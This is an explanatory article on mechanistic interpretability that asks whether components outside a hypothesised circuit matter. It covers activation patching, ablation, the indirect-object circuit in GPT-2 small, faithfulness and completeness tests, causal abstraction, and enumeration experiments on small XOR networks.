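# Do components outside a hypothesised circuit matter? Intervention tests of circuit locality

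## What is a circuit, and what does it claim about the rest of the network?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which aims to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its individual parts. Researchers who name a circuit also claim that the rest of the network makes little difference to the behaviour. They can test that claim by changing parts inside and outside the circuit while the network runs and measuring the output. Most of the evidence comes from toy networks, from GPT-2 small (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and from open models of up to about nine billion parameters. It is an open question whether this evidence carries over to the far larger models now in commercial use.

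### The network as a graph

Most of the language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The layers between input and output contain two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it puts weight on ("attends to") certain earlier tokens and copies information about them to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of many small units called neurons and transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

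Every component adds its output to a running sum of vectors, one per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the combined output of the attention heads and *f* the output of the MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds to it stays there unless a later component deletes it. A head in the tenth layer can therefore read, at least in principle, the output of everything in the nine layers before. The components of a circuit have no private wiring; they read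 from a sum to which all the others contribute as well.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs wherever the output of one node is an input to another. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output, and its complement consists of the edges it leaves out, together with their nodes. Some papers list only nodes, but the outside components are still whatever the hypothesised circuit does not include. Nodes can also be much smaller than a layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through single MLP neurons, so part of an MLP layer may belong to the circuit while the rest lies outside it.

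A small circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model consists of two attention heads. In the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the spaces mark the tokens, a "previous token head" records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", an "induction head" finds that record and raises the logit of "urs", so two nodes and the connection between them are enough to continue a repeated name.

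### Overwriting activations

A component's activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. An intervention overwrites that activation during a run and lets the rest of the network continue computing from the new value. The intervention is in-circuit if the component belongs to the circuit and out-of-circuit otherwise.

The new value often comes from a second input. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This sentence is a clean input, one that triggers the behaviour. A corrupted input is a matched sentence in which the right answer changes or disappears. Changing the last "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, while "When Gary and Nora went out, Naomi gave a drink to" has no right answer. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one of the two sentences, saves a component's activation,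 and copies it into a run on the other. If the preferred name changes, the component carried something that distinguishes the sentences. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the method detects only such differences, so a component that responds in the same way to both sentences will look irrelevant even if the network needs it.

Ablation means replacing an activation so that it no longer carries its normal information. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average over some dataset, and resample ablation with the component's value on another input, which makes resample ablation a form of activation patching. Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies between sentences in the dataset. For example, if every sentence is an English sentence about people and a head's output encodes that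 fact, mean ablation preserves it. The choice of replacement can considerably change the conclusions drawn about a circuit.

Ablation also lets researchers run a circuit. A head inside the circuit normally receives input from components outside it, and the subgraph alone does not determine what that input should be. Researchers use ablated values for that input and run the whole network on the clean sentence.

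### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a short algorithm can solve it by finding all the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Logits are logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 corresponds to rating "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

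The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. (An abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference site gives 28 heads, but the paper's own lists add up to 26.) In the order in which information flows:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
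| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", produce a similar signal from the record that the previous token heads left |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the logit of the name they attend to down instead of up |
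| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do little in the intact model, but take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues supported the chain with interventions inside the circuit, the most striking of which was on the S-inhibition heads. These heads pass on both the position and the name to avoid. When they patched in outputs from sentences where both pointed to the wrong person, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as firmly as it had preferred "Mary". Inverting only the position gave −0.99, while inverting only the name gave 1.77, so the model still favoured "Mary".

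This circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Each head counts only at a particular position in the sentence, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. A name mover head, for example, is inside the circuit at the last word and outside it everywhere else. The MLP layers are neither inside nor outside, because Wang and colleagues left them running as normal in the main experiments. So for this circuit, "outside" means other heads, and the circuit's own heads at other positions.

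To see how much the heads outside the circuit contribute, they mean-ablated all of them at once, using averages over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, which leaves 87% of the original. Researchers call such agreement between the circuit alone and the full model faithfulness. The odds favouring "Mary" fell from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1, so the behaviour clearly remains, but the outside heads clearly contributed to it.

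### The locality claim

A claim that outside components do not matter has four parts: a behaviour, a set of inputs, a kind of intervention and a size of effect. It is true if interventions of that kind on outside components, averaged over those inputs, change the measured behaviour by no more than that size. In a notation close to that of Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, for a model *M*, a circuit *C*, inputs *D* and a score *s*:

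$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(M(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(M(x\mid do(a=\tilde a)))\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon,\qquad a\notin C$$

Here *do* stands for overwriting, *a* for the outside activations, *ã* for their replacement values and ε for the effect threshold, the largest change that counts as no difference. For the IOI circuit, the score is the logit difference, the inputs are sentences from the 15 templates, and the intervention is mean ablation of all outside heads together. The claim is then true for any ε of 0.46 or more. Wang and colleagues measured that number and did not set a limit in advance. If the largest acceptable loss were 5%, the same circuit would not count as local on the same data. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the strict version, in which the behaviour remains intact when every connection outside the circuit is ablated.

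Each of the four parts affects what a circuit claims. For the behaviour, the choice of measure matters. GPT-2 small gets 99.3% on IOI when Wang and colleagues compare the two names with each other, but 79.7% by the accuracy measure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The prompts also differ, so the measure may not account for the whole gap. Still, a circuit that explains why the model prefers one name to the other need not explain why it produces a name at all.

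Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold for the prompts tested and imply nothing about others. For example, Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the right name by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two people and the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the extra "Mary" as well, a pattern that the circuit analysis had not covered.

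The kind of intervention includes how many components one overwrites at a time. In the same paper, GPT-2 small could still do the task when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but removing all of these layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLP layers therefore matter as a group, although roughly speaking no single one does. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends in part on the ablation used to test it.

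*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) is unusually explicit about all this. It considers 14 candidate heads in GPT-2 small and looks for the smallest set that makes a patching intervention succeed at a stated rate, 90% or 95%, over a fixed population of 2,048 prompt pairs. The resulting claim is about what the chosen heads can do, so it is not quite a locality claim, but it has the same parts and is testable.

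People often use the same name for two stronger claims. One is that outside components do nothing at all. The IOI result does not support this, partly because of the missing 13%, but also because mean ablation preserves everything that is constant across the sentences, and the MLP layers were running throughout. The outside components may well supply the grammar, the prediction that a name comes next, or an average level of activity that later components rely on.

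The locality claim also doesn't imply that no other circuit could do the job. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to give the right answer. Ablating the second changes nothing, so the locality claim for the first is true, and by the same reasoning it is true for the second. A researcher who found only one of them would have a correct locality claim but half of the mechanism. Some definitions require more. For Shi and colleagues, one property of an ideal circuit is that removing it eliminates the model's ability to perform the task, which rules out a spare circuit. That is a separate claim and needs its own test, because the locality test leaves the circuit in place.

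Whether this matters in practice depends on what the circuit is used for. One use is to predict how the model will behave on new sentences. The sentences with the extra "Mary" tested one of these predictions. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should make mistakes when both names repeat, and it did. A prediction like this goes wrong if the new sentence also activates a component outside the circuit that was inactive on the old ones.

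Another is editing, where someone alters or removes a circuit to change one behaviour and leave the others alone. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give reason to doubt that such edits can be precise. Across six tasks and five models, with circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as ablating a different task's circuit. Either the two circuits share most of their components, so that an edit to one will damage both behaviours, or components outside the task's circuit matter about as much as those within it. Both possibilities would make a precise edit difficult, though Li and Subramani found circuits of individual neurons to be more specific to their tasks.

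Of the uses of a circuit, monitoring probably depends most on locality. Someone who watches a circuit's activations for signs of a behaviour assumes that the rest of the network does not produce or suppress that behaviour by another route. If outside components can do so, the activations may look normal while the output changes.

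## Which interventions test whether outside components matter?

The most direct test of a locality claim is to change an outside component and see whether the output changes. Researchers also ablate everything outside the circuit, remove the circuit instead, or intervene on both the circuit and the full model and compare the results. A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the table, "the circuit alone" means the network running with every outside component ablated.

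| Test | Operation | Expected result for a sound circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Matched change | Change one in-circuit component in the same way in the circuit alone and in the full model | The output changes by the same amount in both |
| Outside change | Change one outside component in the full model | The output stays the same, within the effect threshold |
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit together | The behaviour survives |
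| Circuit removal | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest running | The behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | Remove the same part *K* of the circuit from the circuit alone and from the full model | The two still agree, whichever part is missing |

In the IOI circuit, for example, patching the S-inhibition heads lowered the full model's logit difference by about 6.7. If outside components don't matter, the same patch should lower the circuit's own logit difference by about as much. If the drop were much smaller in the full model than in the circuit, outside components would be offsetting part of the change.

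Faithfulness also requires a comparison with the full model, because part of a network can do things in isolation that the whole network does not. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for small sets of parameters that predict each token from the previous token alone when nearly all other parameters are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters (not counting embeddings) were enough. The subnetwork's surprisal (the negative log of the probability it assigns to each token) correlated at 0.96 with surprisal calculated from a table of word-pair frequencies. The correlation was only 0.63 for the full model, which mostly does something more sophisticated than predicting from word pairs.

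Removing a circuit tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. As Chang and Bergen point out, this can't show that the circuit is sufficient, because the circuit may rely on other components. For example, it may perform only one step of the task. A sufficient circuit may have a working duplicate, so the locality claim does not predict that removing the circuit will make the behaviour disappear. The test also needs a control, such as removing a different task's circuit, as Li and Subramani did, because the behaviour may disappear only when the removal damages something every task uses.

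The completeness test comes from Wang and colleagues, who define an incompleteness score for every part *K* of the circuit:

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|,\qquad K\subseteq C$$

*F* is the average score on the task (the logit difference, for IOI), *C* is the circuit and *M* is the full model. For a complete circuit, the formula gives a small value for every *K*. If *K* is empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness. If *K* is the whole circuit, the formula compares a network with everything ablated to one where only the outside components remain active. This is close to circuit removal.

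Checking every *K* is infeasible because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random subsets, then whole groups such as all the name movers, and finally a greedy search that added one component at a time to maximise the score. Only the greedy search found large scores for the IOI circuit. Some later researchers distrust such sampling and use "completeness" to refer to circuit removal instead, so completeness results in two papers may come from different experiments.

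### Passing one test and failing another

Three networks small enough to work out by hand show how much the results of these tests can differ. In each, every component has the value 1, the hypothesised circuit is {*a*}, and removing a component sets it to 0.

The first computes *y* = *a* + *b* − *c*, so the output is 1. Removing *b* and *c* together leaves it at 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. But removing *b* alone gives 0 and removing *c* alone gives 2, so both outside components matter and their effects cancel.

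The second computes *y* = max(*a*, *b*), and again the output is 1. Removing *b* doesn't change the output. Since *b* is the only outside component, the circuit passes both the outside-change test and the faithfulness test. But when *a* is removed, *b* produces the whole output.

In the third, *y* = *a* + max(*b*, *c*) = 2, so the redundancy is entirely outside the circuit. Removing either *b* or *c* alone doesn't change the output, but removing both cuts it in half.

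| Network | Matched change | Outside change | Faithfulness | Circuit removal | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* − *c* | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| max(*a*, *b*) | **fail** if *a* is lowered | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| *a* + max(*b*, *c*) | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |

The first and third rows show that the outside-change and faithfulness tests are independent, since each can succeed where the other fails. In the first row, only one of the five tests detects cancellation, the one that changes outside components one at a time. Even the completeness test misses it, because *K* always comes from inside the circuit and the outside components are either all present or all absent.

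Both patterns have counterparts in GPT-2 small. Its later MLP layers resemble the third network, because the model can lose any one of them but not all of them together. The best example of cancellation is a simpler IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison. It leaves out the backup name movers and the two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Run alone, it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their main circuit came within 0.46. But when they patched the direct path from either negative head to the output, the logit difference rose considerably. So by the outside-change test, the simpler circuit leaves out at least two heads that matter. Its good faithfulness score is probably partly due to other missing heads that have the opposite effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as a general, unsolved problem, in which someone finds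 half of the helpful components, misses all the harmful ones, and appears to have recovered the whole behaviour.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers can run most of these tests in two directions. In noising, they run the model on a clean input and overwrite some activations with values from a run on a corrupted input. If the behaviour breaks, those activations were necessary to maintain it. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted input and copy in values from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it.

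Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example. Suppose a later component responds only if components A and B both carry their clean values, like an AND gate. Noising either one breaks the response, so noising components one at a time finds both. Denoising only one of them doesn't restore the response, because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, as in an OR gate, denoising either one restores the response, but noising them one at a time misses both because the other is still clean.

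A null result from noising alone or denoising alone is weak evidence that an outside component doesn't matter. For example, suppose a network computes max(*a*, *b*), and both components are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Noising *b* changes nothing because *a* is still 1. But copying the clean value of *b* into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that *b* is a backup for *a*.

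Denoising is harder to interpret when one component feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the earlier steps. So restoring one or more components can restore a behaviour even if they don't include the whole mechanism that produces it.

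Noising everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit can work without normal outside activity, because the circuit has to compute its own activations while its inputs from outside are corrupted. Denoising everything inside the circuit also seems to combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder, but it doesn't test this. The experimenter holds the circuit's activations at their clean values, so the circuit computes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the noising test for confirming a circuit, with prompts that vary everything the hypothesis says the circuit uses.

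The LessWrong post *comparing across possible worlds* defines four scores by combining denoising and noising with patching inside and outside the circuit. Patching inside measures sufficiency (by denoising) and necessity (by noising), while patching outside measures completeness (by denoising) and independence (by noising). The circuit is incomplete, in yet another sense of the word, if clean values outside it are enough to recover the behaviour, and it is not independent if corrupted values outside it disrupt the behaviour. Independence is thus the noising test of faithfulness, named separately to distinguish it from a circuit's ability to restore the behaviour.

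The direction of patching also affects which components are left outside the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents ACDC, which starts at the output, overwrites incoming connections with corrupted values, keeps those that matter, and repeats this for the components they come from. Most other discovery methods also use noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the resulting circuits. Besides AND and OR gates, it defines an ADDER gate, in which every input contributes separately to the output. Noising finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds those of OR and ADDER gates. A connection that both methods find therefore belongs to an ADDER gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.

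They checked this classification on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For AND gates, removing the second connection added little to the damage from the first, while for ADDER gates it added a good deal. For OR gates, removing a single connection had little effect. The labels are best read as tendencies, because some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class unless the two searches return about equally many connections.

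The argument about faithfulness does not depend on how well the labels work. A faithful circuit needs all the inputs of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore leave each OR gate's other inputs outside the circuit, even though they are working alternatives, because including them would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

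### Several sufficient causes of one effect

Philosophers of causation have long known about the problem behind max(*a*, *b*). In the counterfactual theory that David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened without it. Intervention tests apply this idea to components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have inherited the theory's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

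In a standard example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either rock were missing, the other would still break the bottle. The breakage therefore depends on neither rock, although it would be strange to say that neither caused it. The same can happen in a neural circuit when a component's response levels off. If each of two neurons can bring the response close to its ceiling, ablating one barely changes it, so a search that ablates single neurons will miss both.

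A related case is preemption, where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Mueller puts the backup name movers in this category, since they do little until the name movers are ablated. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already known to matter and search again, whereas overdetermination leaves no obvious component to remove first.

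It is uncertain how often this happens in language models. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components' contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues report in GPT-2 small may be examples, but their test does not distinguish overdetermination from backup behaviour.

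Mueller argues that researchers can miss partial causes even though a network's output varies continuously, whereas the bottle either breaks or doesn't. Researchers usually turn the continuous effects into a yes or no by keeping only the components above some threshold, and two components with overlapping effects can both fall below it. Accepting a few missed components to keep the search tractable isn't safe either, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds.

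Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many combinations. Mueller suggests adding a second kind of intervention, which injects a high activation into an inactive component. A component then counts as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if activating it produces the behaviour. This generalises denoising to cases without a matched pair of inputs, and it would identify *b* as a cause in max(*a*, *b*) on an input where both components are 0.

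A second difficulty is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an outside component can strongly influence a component of the circuit without changing the final output. It then passes the outside-change test even though an explanation of the circuit would have to mention it.

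Mueller found a similar case in Pythia 70M, a small open model. Previous researchers had described a circuit that continues numbered lists, built from features (patterns of activation that a separate network extracts from the model). A feature for "the next item in a sequence" appeared in the circuit's fourth layer with no inputs, because their method kept only what affected the final prediction. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's own activation as the target. This recovered features in earlier layers that the circuit had left out, even though its central feature depended on them. They detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

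### Intervening and interpreting in either order

The theory of causal abstraction gives the matched-change test a general form. It relates a detailed model *M*, such as a neural network, to a simpler model *M\** that is supposed to explain it. One function, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the simpler model. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. In the notation of *Causal Abstraction*, the explanation is exact if, for every intervention *I* that ω covers,

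$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(M^{*}_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

where Solve gives the values that all components take when the model runs. On the left, someone intervenes on the network and then interprets the result. On the right, they first interpret the intervention and then carry it out on the simpler model. Both routes have to end in the same place. If the simpler model is the circuit itself and each of its components stands for its counterpart in the network, this amounts to the matched-change test.

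The equation constrains the effect of changing an outside component only if ω covers that intervention. In the most common form of the theory, researchers assign parts of the network to variables of the simpler model and put the rest into a set of "forgotten" components. ω doesn't translate interventions on forgotten components, so the equation doesn't constrain what happens if someone changes one.

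*Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. The network computes their two differences (with negative results set to 0) and their sum, then adds these three values and halves the total. For 3 and 1, the intermediate values are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. A simpler model omits the component that holds the sum and makes the output depend directly on the two numbers. This model is an exact abstraction of the network, but setting the omitted component to 0 in the network lowers the output from 3 to 1. A component can therefore be safe to leave out of an explanation even when intervening on it changes the output substantially.

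To include locality, we have to add interventions on outside components to the list and translate each one as doing nothing to the circuit. The equation then requires the circuit's values, including its output, to stay the same under these interventions. For faithfulness, *Causal Abstraction* uses a simpler model with only an input, an output and a switch that records whether all connections outside the circuit have been cut. An approximate version of the theory averages the agreement over a chosen distribution of interventions. If that distribution covers only interventions inside the circuit, the average can be high even when outside interventions have large effects.

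### Leaving the complement alone

Not all circuit studies ablate the complement, meaning everything outside the proposed circuit. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia models with about 400 million and one billion parameters learn to match verbs to subjects, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They chose not to ablate the complement because it is difficult to define, especially when the proposed circuit is a single component. The complement of one attention head is almost the entire network, including the layers that turn the head's output into a verb. Other researchers avoid this problem by fixing a scope in advance, such as all attention heads, and ablating only the components in that scope that are outside the circuit.

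Yao and colleagues instead measure two effects of interventions on the circuit itself. Let *G* be the average difference in log probability between "is" and "are". On the singular sentence *b* it should be positive, and on the plural sentence *s* negative. For a component or set of components *C*,

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

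The first measure is the share of the preference that disappears after mean-ablating *C* on the singular sentence. The second is how far the preference moves towards the plural when *C* is given its activations from the plural sentence. A value of 1 means the swap has the same effect as changing "key" to "keys" in the text. By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main channel for agreement in the larger model.

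A high sufficiency score shows that the outside components, which still receive the singular subject, don't carry enough information about it to keep the verb singular. But components after the circuit can still respond to the swap, and they may be essential to producing the plural verb. In the extreme case, *C* could be only the embedding of the word "key". Replacing it with the embedding of "keys" changes the input itself, so the score is exactly 1, even though every attention head and MLP layer is outside the circuit.

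## What happens when every possible circuit can be checked?

Nobody can test every candidate circuit in GPT-2 small, so someone who finds a circuit that passes the tests doesn't know how many others would pass too. In a network with a handful of neurons, a computer can test every circuit. *Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, does this to see whether the usual tests single out one circuit. The author argues that if a method fails even once in such an easy setting, nobody should trust it on a large model. The posts are not peer-reviewed, and they show most results as plots without numbers.

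### Listing the candidates

The networks are small MLPs with two inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of two to four neurons, and one output logit per logic gate. The gates are AND, OR, XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) and IMP (implication, which is 0 only if the first input is 1 and the second is 0). A positive logit means 1 and a negative one means 0. The main experiments use a network trained on XOR. Its neurons apply the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The author added random noise (standard deviation 0.2) to the inputs during training, so the network also learned how to respond near the four exact inputs.

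A candidate circuit has a node mask, which lists the neurons to keep, and an edge mask, which lists the connections to keep between them. With three neurons in each hidden layer there are 18 connections and at most 262,144 ways to keep or drop them, few enough to try every one. The posts refer to circuits by the number of their node mask, such as #34. For most comparisons, the author used only the fullest set of connections for each mask. (The posts give the XOR network two neurons per hidden layer. That allows only 16 combinations of hidden neurons, so either the network was wider or the numbering also counts inputs and outputs.)

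When the author ran the candidates in isolation, several node masks gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many were not contained in one another, so they were distinct circuits rather than larger and smaller versions of the same one. Each of these masks also worked with several different sets of connections. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections didn't single one out, because some circuits tied for the fewest. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already found this kind of ambiguity by enumerating explanations of small networks trained on Boolean functions.

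### A tie between #34 and #44

Two circuits can agree on every answer and still produce quite different logits, so the author compared the candidates with the full network on a wider range of inputs. On noisy inputs, every candidate sometimes disagreed with the full network. The two best were #34 and #44. Near the input (0, 0), the logits of #44 seemed to follow the full network's more closely, but #34 gave the same answer as the full network more often.

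Next, the author stretched the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1. This didn't separate #34 and #44 either, so they were equally good explanations of the network judging by outputs alone.

The result also depended on how the author had trained the network. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the leading candidates were #44, which coped better with noise, and #47, which coped better with stretched inputs. Some circuits did better than the full network on noisy inputs. Training on four exact points does little to constrain what a network does between them, so its parts can behave very differently there. The comparison between #34 and #44 therefore applies to one trained network, and a different circuit might do best in another network that computes XOR equally well.

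### Changing individual neurons

To break the tie, the author changed neurons inside and outside each circuit, setting them to normal or extreme values. Normal values were close to those a neuron takes on the four exact inputs, and extreme values were far outside that range. For neurons inside the circuit, the author used the matched-change test, which assumes that a neuron plays the same role in the circuit alone as in the full network. The author considers this assumption natural but unproven.

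With normal values inside the circuit, #34 tracked the full network slightly better than #44.

With extreme values inside the circuit, most candidates passed, so the test did little to distinguish better candidates from worse ones. The author thinks this is probably because tanh saturates. Its output is about 0.76 for an input of 1 and 0.995 for an input of 3, and hardly changes beyond that. A very large activation in the first hidden layer can therefore push neurons in the second to nearly the same values in the circuit and in the full network, whatever else differs between them. The author notes that other activation functions might give a different result.

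With normal values outside the circuit, the output barely changed, and both #34 and #44 passed easily. The locality claim predicts this result.

With extreme values outside the circuit, every candidate failed, including #34 and #44. Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose an outside neuron in the last hidden layer feeds the output with weight *w*. Changing its activation by Δ changes the logit by *w*Δ, which exceeds an effect threshold ε whenever

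$$|\Delta|>\frac{\varepsilon}{|w|}$$

If *w* is 0.1, moving the neuron across its range from −1 to 1 changes the logit by only 0.2. Setting it to 50 adds about 5, which could easily reverse the answer. Any outside neuron with a direct connection to the output will fail the test if the experimenter sets it to a large enough value. A neuron in the first hidden layer has a more limited effect because its output passes through more tanh functions, but a large value can still saturate neurons in later layers and mask the circuit's signal.

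The author then took what the posts call a naive average of the four scores, and #34 came out ahead. There is no particular reason to weight the four equally. Three of the tests hardly distinguished the two circuits, so the lead seems to come mainly from the small difference on the test with normal values inside the circuit. The author didn't consider the gap large enough to decide between them.

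### Swapping the circuit or its surroundings

In the follow-up, *comparing across possible worlds*, the author treated the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its environment, and calculated the four patching scores for each candidate. As a reminder of what each one involves:

| Score | Activations copied | Run that receives them | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit | Corrupted | The clean output returns |
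| Necessity | Corrupted circuit | Clean | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Clean environment | Corrupted | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted environment | Clean | The clean output remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, so neither score distinguished them. They differed in the effect of the neurons they left out. Circuit #34 alone had the highest score for completeness, and it also had the highest for independence.

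This fits the difference between denoising a circuit and noising its surroundings. Only noising the surroundings makes the circuit compute its own values, so a circuit that relies on outside neurons can score well on sufficiency but poorly on independence. The same reasoning applies to necessity and completeness, which both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment.

The author calls #34 the clear winner, which fairly describes the scores, but calculated them on only the four exact inputs. The author also can't check whether the tests picked the right circuit, knowing that the network should compute XOR but not which of its neurons "really" do so.

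The tests also failed to distinguish between versions of #34 with different connections. All the top versions had the same scores, although some were not contained in others. The author suspects that activation-based methods may have reached a limit here and proposes studying the network's parameters instead. The equal scores may have a simpler explanation. If the swap copies the activations of neurons within the full network, two versions with the same neurons undergo the same swap, so their scores must be equal. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to intervene on individual connections.

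### Does failure at extreme values count against a circuit?

The author interprets the extreme-value test as showing that the circuit is not fully isolated from the neurons outside it. Drawing a circuit treats those neurons as a stable background, but the experiment shows that they can still change the answer. The author compares this to the study of physical systems, where the observer chooses the line between a system and its environment, and another choice might give a different account.

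The obvious reply is that a circuit explains only what a network does with activations that actually occur. This reply is especially strong for this network because a tanh neuron can't output anything above 1 or below −1. If the extreme values were beyond those limits, no input could have produced them.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply, though it covers interventions in general and doesn't discuss these experiments. It distinguishes between harmless departures from normal activations, which don't affect later layers, and "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In one small example, the network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive.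 Adding the average difference between the two classes to an input from class B changes the answer to A as intended, but only because the third unit becomes active, and that unit is inactive for every natural example of A.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B (about seven billion parameters). These pathways stayed silent on all the test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change, but they could determine the answer once an intervention pushed activations to unusual values. This means that a correct circuit can fail a test at extreme values. A circuit that left out one of these pathways would still describe the model's behaviour on the test prompts correctly, but it would fail an out-of-circuit test strong enough to switch the pathway on.

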